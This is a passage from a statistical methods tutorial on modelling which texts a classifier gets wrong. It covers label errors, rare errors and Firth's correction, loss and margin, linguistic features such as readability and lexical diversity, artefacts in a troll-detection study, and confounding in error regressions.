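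### What predicts errors in ethnographic annotation

Goodall and colleagues' study of ethnographic texts illustrates the split by true class. The texts describe rituals in 73 cultures and have a median length of 653 words. The language models ranged from Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to DeepSeek V3.1, with 671 billion, and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. They had to record 121 features of the rituals. The regressions cover 115 of these features, of which 100 are yes-or-no and 15 are multiclass, such as a level of arousal from 0 to 5.

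The models did poorly, with a best F1 score of 0.41. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of "present" answers that are right with the share of present features that the model finds.

To find out where the errors came from, Goodall and colleagues modelled whether each of more than a million answers was correct. They used mixed-effects models, with random effects that give each ritual and each feature its own baseline. The table shows the odds ratios for a correct answer, with 95% confidence intervals.

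| Predictor | Feature truly present | Feature truly absent |
|---|---|---|
| Multiclass instead of yes-or-no | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.35) | 3.99 (1.39 to 11.44) |
| Text length, per standard deviation of its logarithm | 1.08 (1.05 to 1.12) | 0.58 (0.56 to 0.60) |
| How common the feature is, per standard deviation | 1.09 (0.75 to 1.59) | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.35) |

When a feature is multiclass, the odds of a correct detection fall by 90%, but the odds of a correct rejection roughly quadruple. Goodall and colleagues suggest that the models often default to "absent" or zero for such features, which is correct whenever the feature is absent. The odds of detection are probably also low because an answer that marks arousal as present but gives the wrong level counts as an error. The intervals are wide despite the million answers because only 15 features are multiclass.

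Common features produce more false positives. Each standard deviation increase in how common a feature is cuts the odds of a correct rejection by 77%, with no clear change in detection.

The question format also had opposite effects in the two classes. Asking Llama 3.2 about several features at once, instead of one at a time, cut the odds of a correct detection to about a third (odds ratio 0.32) but raised the odds of a correct rejection 91-fold. Llama had labeled features "present" far too often when asked about them one at a time, and it did so less often in the new format. Pooled correctness would have shown only a large improvement, because most features are absent from most texts.

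The measured predictors also explain different amounts of variance in the two classes. For present features, the choice of language model and question format accounts for 3.6% of the variance in correctness. Adding properties of the text raises this to 3.8%, and then adding properties of the annotation task raises it to 22.5%. For absent features, the corresponding figures are 24.9%, 29.3% and 34.8%. Text properties therefore add 0.2 percentage points for present features and 4.4 for absent ones. These small shares suggest that linguistic features may explain little of a classifier's errors, although they might explain more in another task.

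Goodall and colleagues also fitted a linear model with each text's F1 score as the outcome. Longer texts had slightly lower scores, but neither readability nor lexical diversity (the variety of a text's vocabulary) was a significant predictor. Scores on the Gunning Fog readability index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, ranged from 6.4 to 19.9. Lexical diversity also varied widely, so a lack of variation does not explain the lack of an effect. The standard errors in the supplement imply that a change of one standard deviation in either measure changes F1 by at most about 0.013.

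In this model, the choice of language model and question format explains about a third of the variance, and text properties add two or three percentage points. The main text and the supplement give slightly different figures. When each ritual has its own baseline, the explained share rises to 65–72%, so some rituals are consistently harder than others for reasons the measured properties don't explain.

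These null results apply to F1, which combines missed features and false positives in one score. A property that increased both correct detections and false positives could leave F1 unchanged, just as capitals left the troll detector's pooled accuracy unchanged. Readability and lexical diversity could therefore still matter within each true class.

### When the label is wrong

An error regression counts every disagreement with the label as the classifier's mistake. In the ethnographic study, a single expert labelled all but six of the 115 features. For those six, which concern synchronised activities such as singing and marching, two people coded each text independently. Their false positive rate averaged 4%, but they missed about half of the features that were present. If the single expert was similarly cautious, some of the models' false positives were features that the expert overlooked.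 Long texts contain more to overlook, so this may account for part of the odds ratio of 0.58 for length.

Even a few wrong labels matter when the classifier is good. Suppose a classifier assigns 10,000 texts to two classes and is truly right 95% of the time, and 5% of the labels are wrong, independently of the classifier's mistakes. It will appear to make 950 errors, but in half of them the classifier is right and the label is wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates that between 6% and 21% of the labels in the datasets it examined are wrong.

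Wrong labels make real effects look smaller if they are equally common in all kinds of text. Suppose the classifier is right on 98% of long texts and 92% of short ones, an odds ratio of 4.26. If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, the apparent accuracies are 93.2% and 87.8%, and the odds ratio falls to 1.90. In medical research, *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that randomly misclassifying a yes-or-no outcome pulls estimates towards no effect. In the simulations of *Impact of Imperfect Disease Detection on the Identification of Risk Factors*, the more cases the disease test missed, the more severely logistic regression underestimated a risk factor's odds ratio.

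Label errors that depend on the feature can do more harm, because they can create a spurious effect. If a classifier is right on 95% of texts of any length, but 2% of short texts and 10% of long texts have wrong labels, its apparent accuracy is 93.2% on short texts and 86% on long ones. The odds ratio for long versus short texts is then 0.45, entirely because of the wrong labels. Sarcastic or ambiguous texts are a likely source of such errors, since annotators also find them hard.

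The best remedy is to have people recheck a sample of the labels without seeing the classifier's predictions. The sample should include texts that the classifier apparently got right, because the classifier and the annotator may have made the same mistake. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) shows a useful way to sort the disagreements. Physicists first checked whether each problem was well posed and its reference solution correct. If so, they decided whether the language model or the automatic grader had made the mistake. An error regression should count only the classifier's own errors.

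If rechecking is too expensive, another model can flag suspicious labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* found that when language models contradicted a label with more than 95% confidence, the label was wrong in over two thirds of cases. In the rest, the models were wrong, so deleting every flagged text would also remove real errors, mostly confident ones. It is safer to fit the regression with and without the flagged texts and report both results.

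*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of AI systems that choose actions in simulated tasks, reports its main measure with and without wrongly labeled records. That measure is the share of a system's errors made after it had read the situation correctly. The wrong labels named a different container from the one in the text, while strong systems almost always gave the container in the text. Removing the 398 affected records raised the share from 66% to 71% for one system and from 81% to 89% for another, so the wrong labels had weakened the main finding rather than caused it.

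If the analyst knows how often the labels are wrong, the regression can correct for it. *Determination of Offset Values in Binary Regression Models* does this by adding fixed terms, called offsets, to the equation. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates, which again have to come from rechecking the labels.

### When there are too few errors

A classifier with 99% accuracy makes only 20 errors on 2,000 texts. If half of the texts have some yes-or-no feature and the errors split evenly, the standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/10 + 1/10 + 1/990 + 1/990) = 0.45. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 2.41, so the data are compatible with the feature more than doubling or more than halving the odds of a right answer.

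Keeping the true label in the equation makes the shortage worse. The four features, the label and the product of the label with each feature require nine coefficients besides the intercept, which leaves about two errors per coefficient. A common rule in medical research is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per coefficient. Nine coefficients would therefore require 90 errors, and this classifier would have to label 9,000 texts to make that many.

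Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) simulated 465 scenarios with 10,000 datasets each in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* and concluded that the evidence for the rule is weak. They found that ordinary logistic regression exaggerates effects in small samples. The size of the exaggeration depends on the strength of the effect and the total sample size as well as on the number of cases per coefficient, so no fixed number of errors is safe for every analysis. With 6 to 10 cases per coefficient, the average exaggeration in one set of scenarios was 8%, and the worst was 31%.

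With few errors, the estimation can also fail completely. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 texts contain a web address and the classifier gets all of them right, while the 20 errors are among the other 1,900. The odds of a right answer for texts with an address are then 100/0, so the odds ratio is infinite. The software keeps increasing the coefficient because each increase makes the data slightly more probable. This problem, called separation, occurs when a feature, or a weighted sum of several features, divides the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly or, as here, when one side of the division contains only right or only wrong answers. Separation can occur even if web addresses have no effect on correctness. If the error rate were 1% for all texts, 100 texts would contain no errors about 37% of the time.

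Under separation, software often still prints a coefficient estimate, but *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* explains that its value depends on when the program stops searching. The clearest warning sign is a very large standard error, which *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* uses as a simple test for separation.

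Firth's correction solves the estimation problem by adding a penalty for extreme coefficients. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients that maximise the likelihood L(β), the probability of the observed outcomes. Firth's version maximises

L(β) × √det I(β)

where I(β) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* notes that this always gives finite coefficients. With a single yes-or-no feature, it is the same as adding half a text to each cell of the table. In the example, the odds ratio becomes (100.5/0.5)/(1,880.5/20.5) = 2.19.

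In the simulations by van Smeden and colleagues, Firth's correction removed almost all of the exaggeration. They calculated its confidence intervals from the penalised likelihood, because the usual intervals of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate can be misleading when the estimates are skewed. The correction also pulls predicted probabilities slightly towards one half. In the example it predicts 21 errors instead of 20, so an analyst who needs accurate probabilities should also adjust the intercept. These adjustments add no information about the errors, so the interval for web addresses would still be very wide, and only more labelled texts could narrow it much.

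### Loss and margin as outcomes

Most classifiers give a probability for each class as well as a predicted label. The analyst can use q, the probability given to the true label, to measure how right or wrong each prediction was, either as the loss, −ln q, or as the margin, ln(q/(1−q)).

| Probability of the true label | Correctness | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
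| 0.49 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 4.61 | −4.60 |

Correctness has the same value in the first two rows and opposite values in the middle two, although the middle two predictions are almost identical. With loss or margin as the outcome, the analyst can use linear regression, and every text contributes information. If half of 2,000 texts have a feature, the 95% interval for the difference in average margin extends about 0.09 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. This precision makes margin attractive when there are only 20 errors.

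A feature can affect the margin without affecting accuracy. If long texts have an average margin of 6 and short ones 8, the classifier may still get nearly all of both right. If loss is the outcome instead, a few confident mistakes can dominate it. Some of these will be mislabeled texts, since a good classifier confidently predicts the correct label even when the recorded one is wrong.

Neither measure is reliable on the texts used for training. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) found that wrongly labelled examples at first stood out by their loss and a related margin. After forty passes through the training data, they looked like correctly labelled ones because the network had learned the wrong labels.

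Loss and margin also depend on the true label, so, like correctness, they need to be analysed separately by class. The analyst can instead use the log-odds of one fixed class, such as "troll", as the outcome and include the true label and its products with the linguistic features as predictors. This is the continuous version of modelling the predicted class. *Represented but misread* (2026) used a similar score to study how well language models distinguish AI-written from human texts. It calculated sensitivity as d′ = √2 × z(AUC), where AUC is the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. This measure does not depend on the model's threshold for choosing between the two answers.

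Language models that write free text can also provide probabilities. For trivia questions, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) compared the log-probabilities that a model gave to the correct answer and to its own wrong answer. If a model returns only its answer, the analyst can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Goodall and colleagues asked four models each question ten times. Accuracy was 81% when more than 90% of the answers agreed and 68% when no more than half did. Agreement correlated with accuracy most strongly for GPT-OSS 120B (0.36) and not at all for Llama 3.2. Qwen 3 gave the same answer 99.5% of the time on average but was right only 67% of the time, so its agreement rate would be a poor substitute for correctness.

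## Choosing and measuring linguistic features

Software can compute hundreds of features for a text. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) considered 327 in *Who and What?*, a study of why people disagree about whether a comment is hateful or offensive. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) uses 33, from readability to writing errors, to study when machines and people give similar marks. A good classifier makes too few errors to support a regression on so many features, so the analyst has to choose a handful, preferably ones that are likely to affect that classifier.

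### The main families

Most of the examples here come from this invented film review: "I did not enjoy the film. The plot, which the director adapted from a novel, never made sense."

The simplest feature is length, which is 18 words for this review. Longer texts usually contain more evidence about their class, which is probably why the troll detector did better on them. They also contain more material that can mislead a classifier, and some models ignore everything beyond a maximum length. A longer task can be harder even if none of its parts is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if all ten answers are right. A model that gets each sum right 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 82% of such tests.

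Word frequency measures how often a text's words occur in a reference collection. A network learns about a word mainly from the training texts that contain it, so rare words are a likely source of errors. Very common words tend to occur in every class and are weak evidence for any of them. The most common words dominate an average of raw counts, as "time" does in Monakhov's example tweet. Logarithms reduce this problem. The tweet's mean base-10 logarithm is 2.40, which corresponds to a count of 254 rather than the raw average of 681, and "time" contributes only a fifth of that mean. Monakhov also seems to have counted words in the 60,000 test tweets. Counts from the other 240,000 would have better reflected the text the network learned from.

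The usual measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. The review has 18 words, 16 of them distinct because "the" occurs three times, so its ratio is 16/18 = 0.89. A varied text is more likely to contain words that were rare in training, so the classifier might make more errors on it. But the ratio depends heavily on text length and often measures little else.

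Readability formulas estimate how difficult a text is for human readers. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, for example, is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The review has nine words per sentence and 25 syllables in 18 words, which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 4.3, about the level of an American fourth-grader. There is little reason to expect a neural network to struggle with a word because it has four syllables. If a readability score does predict errors, the cause may be only one of its components. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) separates the components of changes in Flesch-Kincaid scores for this reason, and an error regression can likewise use sentence length and word length as separate features. *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features* (2025) uses four readability indices, including Coleman-Liau,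 which replaces syllables with characters because software can count them more reliably. None of these formulas would work on Monakhov's cleaned tweets, which have no punctuation to show where sentences end.

Measures of syntax describe how a sentence fits together. A program called a dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) defines mean dependency distance as the average number of words that these links span. In the review's second sentence, "plot" is nine words from its verb "made", and the 11 links span 27 words, an average of 2.45, compared with 1.8 in the first sentence. A classifier might fail to connect words that are far apart, so long links should lead to more errors.

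There is little evidence for this. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested whether five features of legal rules predict how strongly language models' compliance verdicts depend on the rule's text. The features included readability, cross-references and the depth of the dependency tree, which is the number of links between the main verb and the words furthest down. After correction for multiple tests, only depth correlated significantly with this dependence, at 0.57. Verdicts depended more on the text when rules had deeper trees, but one would expect the opposite if complex syntax simply confused the models.

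The review contains two negations, "not" and "never", so a classifier that relies on single words could misread it as favourable because of "enjoy". *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested the effect of wording by editing descriptions of violent events and recording whether a model's answer changed. In Cameroon, edits involving negation changed the answer of Llama 3.2 in 3 of 13 cases, but neutral edits did so in 4 of 15, so these few cases show no special effect of negation. Phrases that condemned one side's conduct had a clearer effect, changing the answers of OLMo 2, another general-purpose model, in 34% of cases in Nigeria. AfroConfliBERT, a smaller model that Muki and Owolabi had trained on 81,104 events from the same database, did not change its answer after any edit in Cameroon. A feature that predicts one classifier's errors may therefore fail to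 predict another's.

For dialect and code-mixing (switching between languages), a simple measure is the share of words from outside the main language. In "Mañana vamos to the beach con my cousins", it is 3/8. Such words are often rare in training texts, so errors should be more common. But annotators may also disagree more about these texts. Maurer and colleagues describe earlier work in which more conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more toxic than other annotators did. Dialect could therefore be related to correctness through its effect on the label as well as on the prediction. The troll study had little such variation, because Monakhov kept only troll tweets marked as English and deleted 5,054 congressional tweets that a language-identification program had classed as foreign.

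Distance from the training data measures how much a text differs from the training texts. If "director" and "adapted" never occurred in training, the share of unseen words in the review would be 2/18, or 0.11. A more refined measure is one minus the cosine similarity between the text's embedding and that of the nearest training text. Errors should increase with distance, because the classifier was trained on fewer similar texts. In Muki and Owolabi's study, the two models trained on the conflict database were right 94–97% of the time, while the four general-purpose models were right 62–79% of the time. The training data for most large language models are secret, so an analyst needs a substitute. Zhou and colleagues use a rating of "atypicality", which estimates how unlikely a question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests.

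### Measurement error in features

Even a word count can fail to measure what its name suggests. In one of the datasets Maurer and colleagues studied, comments with more words for moral defects received lower offensiveness ratings. Many of these comments were ironic or stated moral objections to someone else's position.

Word lists cannot identify irony or the background knowledge a text requires, so researchers increasingly have language models rate such features. Zhou and colleagues wrote scoring guides for 18 demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o then scored 16,108 test questions from 0 to 5 on each demand, and Zhou and colleagues used the scores to predict whether another model would answer correctly. They fitted a logistic curve to Llama-3.1-405B's results on about 3,800 questions that mainly demand knowledge of the natural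 sciences. The model's estimated chance of a correct answer falls to one half at a demand score of 4.3.

GPT-4o's scores agreed well with the consensus of five people, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 depending on the demand, but even a fairly accurate annotator can distort an error regression. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 texts are sarcastic, and that a classifier gets 70% of these and 90% of the others right, which gives an odds ratio of 0.26. A language model flags 80% of the sarcastic texts and 10% of the others as sarcastic, regardless of whether the classifier was right. The odds ratio for flagged against unflagged texts is then 0.41. Random errors in a feature hide part of its effect, just as random errors in the labels do. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that large errors that are correlated with other variables make estimates inconsistent, so that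 they would not converge to the right value even with unlimited data.

The classifier and the annotating model are likely to make correlated errors when the same texts are hard for both. Suppose the classifier gets 90% of texts right, whether or not they are sarcastic. The annotating model never flags a text that isn't sarcastic, but it flags 90% of the sarcastic texts the classifier got right and only 50% of those the classifier got wrong.

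| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Truly sarcastic | 180 | 20 |
| Flagged as sarcastic | 162 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 738 | 90 |

The odds ratio for flagged texts is (162/10)/(738/90) = 1.98, so sarcasm seems to double the odds of a right answer, even though the annotations are 97% accurate. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) also warns that accuracy above 90% does not prevent bias. The risk of bias is probably greatest when the annotating model and the classifier are the same model or close relatives.

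Experts can measure the problem by rechecking a sample of the annotations. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests rechecking 5–10% of the texts. For an error regression, the sample needs extra misclassified texts, since 5% of the 1,000 texts here would include only about five misclassified ones. If the recheck revealed the detection rates of 90% and 50%, the analyst could estimate the true numbers of sarcastic texts as 162/0.9 = 180 and 10/0.5 = 20, and the odds ratio would return to 1.

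Replacing the annotations that the experts checked is not enough, because mistakes in the remaining annotations can still bias the result (*Large Language Model Hacking*, 2025). *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software that uses the checked sample to correct the regression itself, including ppi_py for Python and dsl for R. If there are no expert labels, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* offers a correction based on three or more imperfect annotations of each text, for example from different models. This correction would presumably help little if the models all made the same mistakes.

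Averaging repeated annotations also reduces random error, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes every time. *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) averages three runs for numerical features of exam questions, such as the number of steps in a solution.

The annotating model's probabilities are also worth saving, not only its final answers. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared the two in regressions where the annotated category was the outcome. Without human labels, probabilities gave more accurate coefficients in only five of nine comparisons. Combined with a human-labelled sample, they did so in all nine, and one correction method reduced the typical error by 3% to 21%. The results may differ when the annotated category is a predictor, but storing the probabilities takes little effort.

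### Predictors that depend on the errors

An analyst must be able to compute every predictor without knowing which texts the classifier got wrong. Length and negation meet this requirement, but "cross-tweet words representation", which has the largest coefficient in the troll study, does not.

The predictor rests on lists of exclusive words, which occur only in correctly classified tweets or only in misclassified ones. Practically all other words get the smaller weight of 0.5, so the score of a tweet with N words, k of them exclusive, is

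(1.1k + 0.5(N − k)) / 0.1N = 5 + 6k/N

Despite its complicated construction, the predictor is just the share of exclusive words on a scale from 5 to 11.

The score is skewed because the network got 91.1% of the tweets right, even though words exclusive to right tweets count as much as words exclusive to wrong ones. Suppose that 91.1% of the tweets were marked "right" at random and the rest "wrong". If a word occurs in n tweets and we start from one marked right, the word is exclusive only if the other n − 1 are also right, which has probability 0.911^(n−1). If we start from a wrong tweet, the other n − 1 must all be wrong, which has probability 0.089^(n−1).

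| Tweets that contain the word | Chance it is exclusive, from a right tweet | Chance it is exclusive, from a wrong tweet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.00006 |
| 11 | 0.39 | practically 0 |

Correctly classified tweets would therefore tend to have a larger share of exclusive words, even though correctness had nothing to do with the tweets' language. The regression would give the predictor a positive coefficient, as Monakhov's did. The exclusive word in the example tweet, "deaf", occurs 11 times in the sample. If each occurrence is in a different tweet, a word this frequent would be exclusive 39% of the time by chance.

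The article's word counts look much like what chance would produce. The correctly classified tweets contain 93% of all the words in the test set and 95% of the distinct words that appear in only one group. Monakhov treated the difference in exclusive vocabulary as a finding: 76% of the distinct words in the correctly classified tweets appear only there, against 15% for the misclassified tweets. But the correctly classified tweets contain 13 times as many words, so most rare words would end up there by chance.

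The artefact can distort other coefficients too. In the lottery, nearly all the exclusive words in a wrong tweet occur in no other tweet, while those in a right tweet include somewhat more common words. So of two tweets with the same share of exclusive words, the one with rarer words is more likely to be wrong. That would make the coefficient of the "unique words ratio" negative, and in Monakhov's equation it is large and negative (−3.12).

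Finding out how much of the reported coefficient of 4.14 for cross-tweet words representation comes from this artefact requires rerunning the analysis. Monakhov's check on new tweets could not reveal the artefact, because the word lists drew on those tweets too. A shuffling test could reveal it. The analyst randomly redistributes the "right" and "wrong" marks among the 60,000 tweets, rebuilds the word lists from the shuffled marks, recomputes the predictor, draws a new balanced sample and refits the regression. Repeating this a few hundred times shows what coefficients arise when the marks are unrelated to the tweets' words. If they centre on zero, the artefact is negligible, but if they centre on 3, it could account for most of the 4.14.

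The analyst must rebuild the predictor after every shuffle. If the old scores were kept, the shuffle would break their link with correctness, so the coefficients would centre on zero and the predictor would wrongly pass the test.

Analysts can still learn features from errors if they test those features on different texts. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) does this with questions from two American medical licensing exams. Claude Opus 5 received 836 questions with their observed difficulty and wrote a guide to judging a question's difficulty, without access to the questions used for testing. Monakhov could similarly have built the word lists from half of the test tweets and fitted and tested the regression on the other half.

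The same precaution applies when an analyst notices a lot of sarcasm in a classifier's errors and adds sarcasm as a feature. The analyst can measure sarcasm without knowing which texts were misclassified, but chose the feature because of those errors, so a fair test needs texts the analyst has not read. When a language model annotates the texts, its instructions should leave out both the classifier's prediction and the true label. Wang and Li gave their models only the text and the coding instructions.

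### Type-token ratio and sample size

A second artefact in the troll study also arises because there are far more correctly classified tweets than misclassified ones. Linguists call each word in a text, counting repeats, a token, and each distinct word a type. The sentence "I saw a man with a saw", an example from *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (Labbé, Labbé and Savoy, 2026), has seven tokens and five types, so its type-token ratio is 5/7 = 0.71.

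The ratio falls as a text grows, because more of its words repeat earlier ones. Suppose we draw four of the seven tokens at random. "I", "man" and "with" occur once each, so each has a 4/7 chance of being in the sample. "A" and "saw" occur twice each, so each has a 6/7 chance of appearing at least once. Adding these chances gives an average of 3.43 types per sample. The average ratio for four tokens is therefore 0.86, compared with 0.71 for the whole sentence.

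Monakhov pooled all the right tweets and all the wrong ones and found type-token ratios of 5.24% and 19.78%. The article concludes that the wrong tweets are lexically more diverse. But the first figure comes from 646,092 words and the second from 48,135. According to a rule of thumb called Heaps' law, vocabulary grows roughly with the square root of text length. The whole test set has 35,362 types in 694,227 tokens, so a random sample of 48,135 tokens would have about

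35,362 × √(48,135/694,227) = 9,311 types

and a ratio of 19.3%. Size alone could therefore explain almost the entire difference. The estimate is rough, since vocabulary grows faster in some collections than in others. With an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the expected ratio would be 14.8%, and the wrong tweets would indeed be unusually diverse. To settle the question, one could draw many random sets of right tweets with 48,135 words each and compare their ratios with 19.78%.

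Labbé and colleagues make this kind of correction for presidential debates. In the first debate of 2024, Donald Trump used 1,184 types in 8,064 tokens (14.7%) and Joe Biden used 1,193 types in 6,729 tokens (17.7%). They estimate that Trump would have used 1,062 types in a speech as long as Biden's, or 15.8%, so length accounts for about a third of the gap. Simple random draws were not accurate enough for this estimate. They overestimated the number of types partway through Trump's speech by more than 10%, because words cluster by topic in real speech.

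Length also distorts the ratio of a single text. *Analyzing Traditional and Neural Approaches to Multilingual Readability Assessment* (2026) examines models that sort sentences by difficulty for language learners. Longer sentences are usually harder and have lower ratios, so a high ratio pushed predictions towards easier levels. A length-corrected version pushed them towards harder levels in Arabic, Hindi and Russian.

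The best-known alternatives measure diversity over a fixed number of words or count how many words it takes to reach a fixed ratio. HD-D uses the calculation shown for the four-token sample, usually with samples of 42 tokens. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) is the average ratio across every run of, say, 50 consecutive tokens. The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) divides the text's length by the number of times the ratio falls to 0.72, restarting the ratio calculation each time, and averages the results from a forward and a backward pass. If a 200-word text reaches the threshold four times forwards and five times backwards, its MTLD is (50 + 40)/2 = 45.

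McCarthy and Jarvis (2010), in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D*, reported that MTLD was the only measure they tested that did not vary with text length. Bestgen, in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, compared ten measures on essays by learners of English and found that length affected HD-D the least. MATTR and MTLD also did well, while the plain type-token ratio and three mathematical transformations of it did badly.

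The better measures still depend on the chosen sample size or threshold. Some essays were more diverse than others at one setting and less diverse at another. In one set of essays, the correlation between HD-D and writing quality rose from 0.29 to 0.34 as the sample size increased from 24 to 240 tokens. An analyst should therefore try several settings and check that the regression's conclusions hold across them. In *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, Bestgen (2025) describes a further weakness of MATTR, which is that a word's influence depends on its position. In a 60-word text with a window of 50, the first word is in only one window, while a word in the middle is in all 11.

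These measures are of little use for single tweets. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients, computes MTLD only for conversations with at least 100 words from the patient, because MTLD is unstable for very short texts. Monakhov's cleaned tweets are far shorter and seldom repeat a word, so it is better to leave lexical diversity out of the regression or to measure it for each author, using equally large samples of their tweets.

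## Separating one feature's association from another's

Features of texts tend to occur together. Long texts contain more quotations, negations and rare words than short ones, so an analyst who tests one feature at a time may attribute another feature's effect to it. Including several features in one regression can separate their associations with error, but each coefficient's meaning then depends on which other features are included.

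### What "holding constant" means

Suppose a classifier has labelled 2,060 film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The analyst suspects that quoted dialogue causes errors, because a character's words don't express the reviewer's opinion.

| | Right with a quotation | Right without | Odds ratio for quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | 150 of 200 | 640 of 800 | 0.75 |
| Long reviews | 600 of 640 | 400 of 420 | 0.75 |
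| All reviews | 750 of 840 | 1,040 of 1,220 | 1.44 |

With quotation as the only predictor, its coefficient is ln 1.44 = 0.37, so quotations seem to help. But 60% of the long reviews contain one and only 20% of the short ones, and the classifier does much better on long reviews. Among reviews of similar length, a quotation lowers the odds of a right answer by a quarter. With length in the equation, the regression gives

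log(p/(1−p)) = 1.39 − 0.29 × quotation + 1.61 × long

and the coefficient for quotation has changed sign, because −0.29 is ln 0.75. "Holding length constant" refers to this comparison between reviews of the same length. Nobody actually keeps the length of a review fixed while adding a quotation to it.

The coefficient for quotation would have fallen to zero if the odds ratio had been 1 in both length groups, and would only have shrunk if the ratio had been 1.2 in both. A coefficient can also grow when another feature is added, if the two features' associations with correctness had been partly cancelling out. A coefficient can shrink, become zero or change sign only if the added feature is associated with both the first feature and correctness.

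When length is a word count, few reviews have exactly the same length, so the regression adjusts for length by assuming that the log-odds change linearly with it. The adjustment is less accurate if that assumption is wrong. Recording length only as short or long also makes the adjustment incomplete. If the long reviews with quotations are longer than the long reviews without them, the coefficient for quotation still includes part of the effect of length.

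### Confounders and features on the path

Length is a confounder in this example because it influences both whether a review contains a quotation and whether the classifier classifies it correctly. Leaving length out of the regression made quotations seem to help the classifier.

For an analyst interested in length, quotation is a mediator, meaning that it lies on a path from length to error. Longer reviews have more room for quotations, and quotations cause errors. Without quotation in the equation, the odds ratio for long against short reviews is (1,000/60)/(790/210) = 4.43, which measures how much better the classifier does on long reviews as they are, quotations included. With quotation in the equation, the ratio is e^1.61, or 5, which measures how much better the classifier would do if long reviews contained no more quotations than short ones. An analyst who wants to know whether a minimum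 length would improve accuracy needs the 4.43.

An analyst can't tell from the table of counts which feature is the confounder and which is the mediator, and has to decide from knowledge of how the texts were produced. Properties settled before the feature of interest, such as the author, genre or topic, can be confounders, while properties that result from it can be mediators.

### Why one table answers several questions

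The two coefficients in the film-review equation measure different kinds of effect, though a published table would list them side by side. The −0.29 is the whole effect of a quotation, if length is the only confounder. The 1.61 leaves out the part of length's effect that occurs through quotations. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against interpreting all the coefficients in such a table the same way. The name comes from medical articles, which often print these coefficients in their second table.

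Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. In it, age influences smoking, infection and stroke, and smoking influences infection and stroke. The equation is

log(p/(1−p)) = b0 + b1 × HIV + b2 × smoking + b3 × age

In this model, the HIV coefficient, b1, is the total effect of HIV on the log-odds of a stroke. But the smoking coefficient, b2, omits any effect smoking has by making HIV infection more likely, and the age coefficient, b3, omits any effect age has through smoking and infection.

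Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured factor, which we can call stress, that influences only smoking and stroke. The coefficient for HIV is still correct, because stress is linked to infection only through smoking, which the equation already includes. The coefficient for smoking is wrong, because it includes part of the effect of stress. The coefficient for age is wrong too. If age and stress both lead people to smoke, then among people who smoke equally, the younger ones tend to be more stressed, because something other than age must account for their smoking. Comparing old and young people who smoke equally therefore also compares less stressed people with more stressed ones. So adding a feature to a regression can create bias as well as remove it.

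Topic could easily confound an error regression, because it influences a text's length and vocabulary, and some topics are harder for a classifier than others. In Monakhov's equation for the troll detector, the odds ratio of 1.51 for length omits any influence that length has through the vocabulary features. Two of those features, mean word frequency and average word rank, summarise the same words, so it makes little sense to ask which causes the other. Their coefficients are best read as plain comparisons between tweets.

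Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the coefficient of the main variable and listing the other variables in a footnote. Another solution is to fit a separate regression for each variable. In the stroke example, the regression for HIV would include all three variables, the one for smoking would leave out HIV, and the one for age would contain age alone. For the film reviews, the analyst would take the effect of quotation from the equation with both features and the effect of length from an equation with length alone.

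### Which words speech recognisers got wrong

Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning's study of speech recognition is an early and unusually thorough example of this kind of adjustment. They analysed two systems, one from SRI International and its partners and one from Cambridge University. Both were among the four best research systems of 2004, but recognisers have changed so much since then that these systems' errors are mainly of historical interest. On 72 telephone conversations between 144 speakers, the SRI system had a word error rate of 18.8% and the Cambridge system 17.0%.

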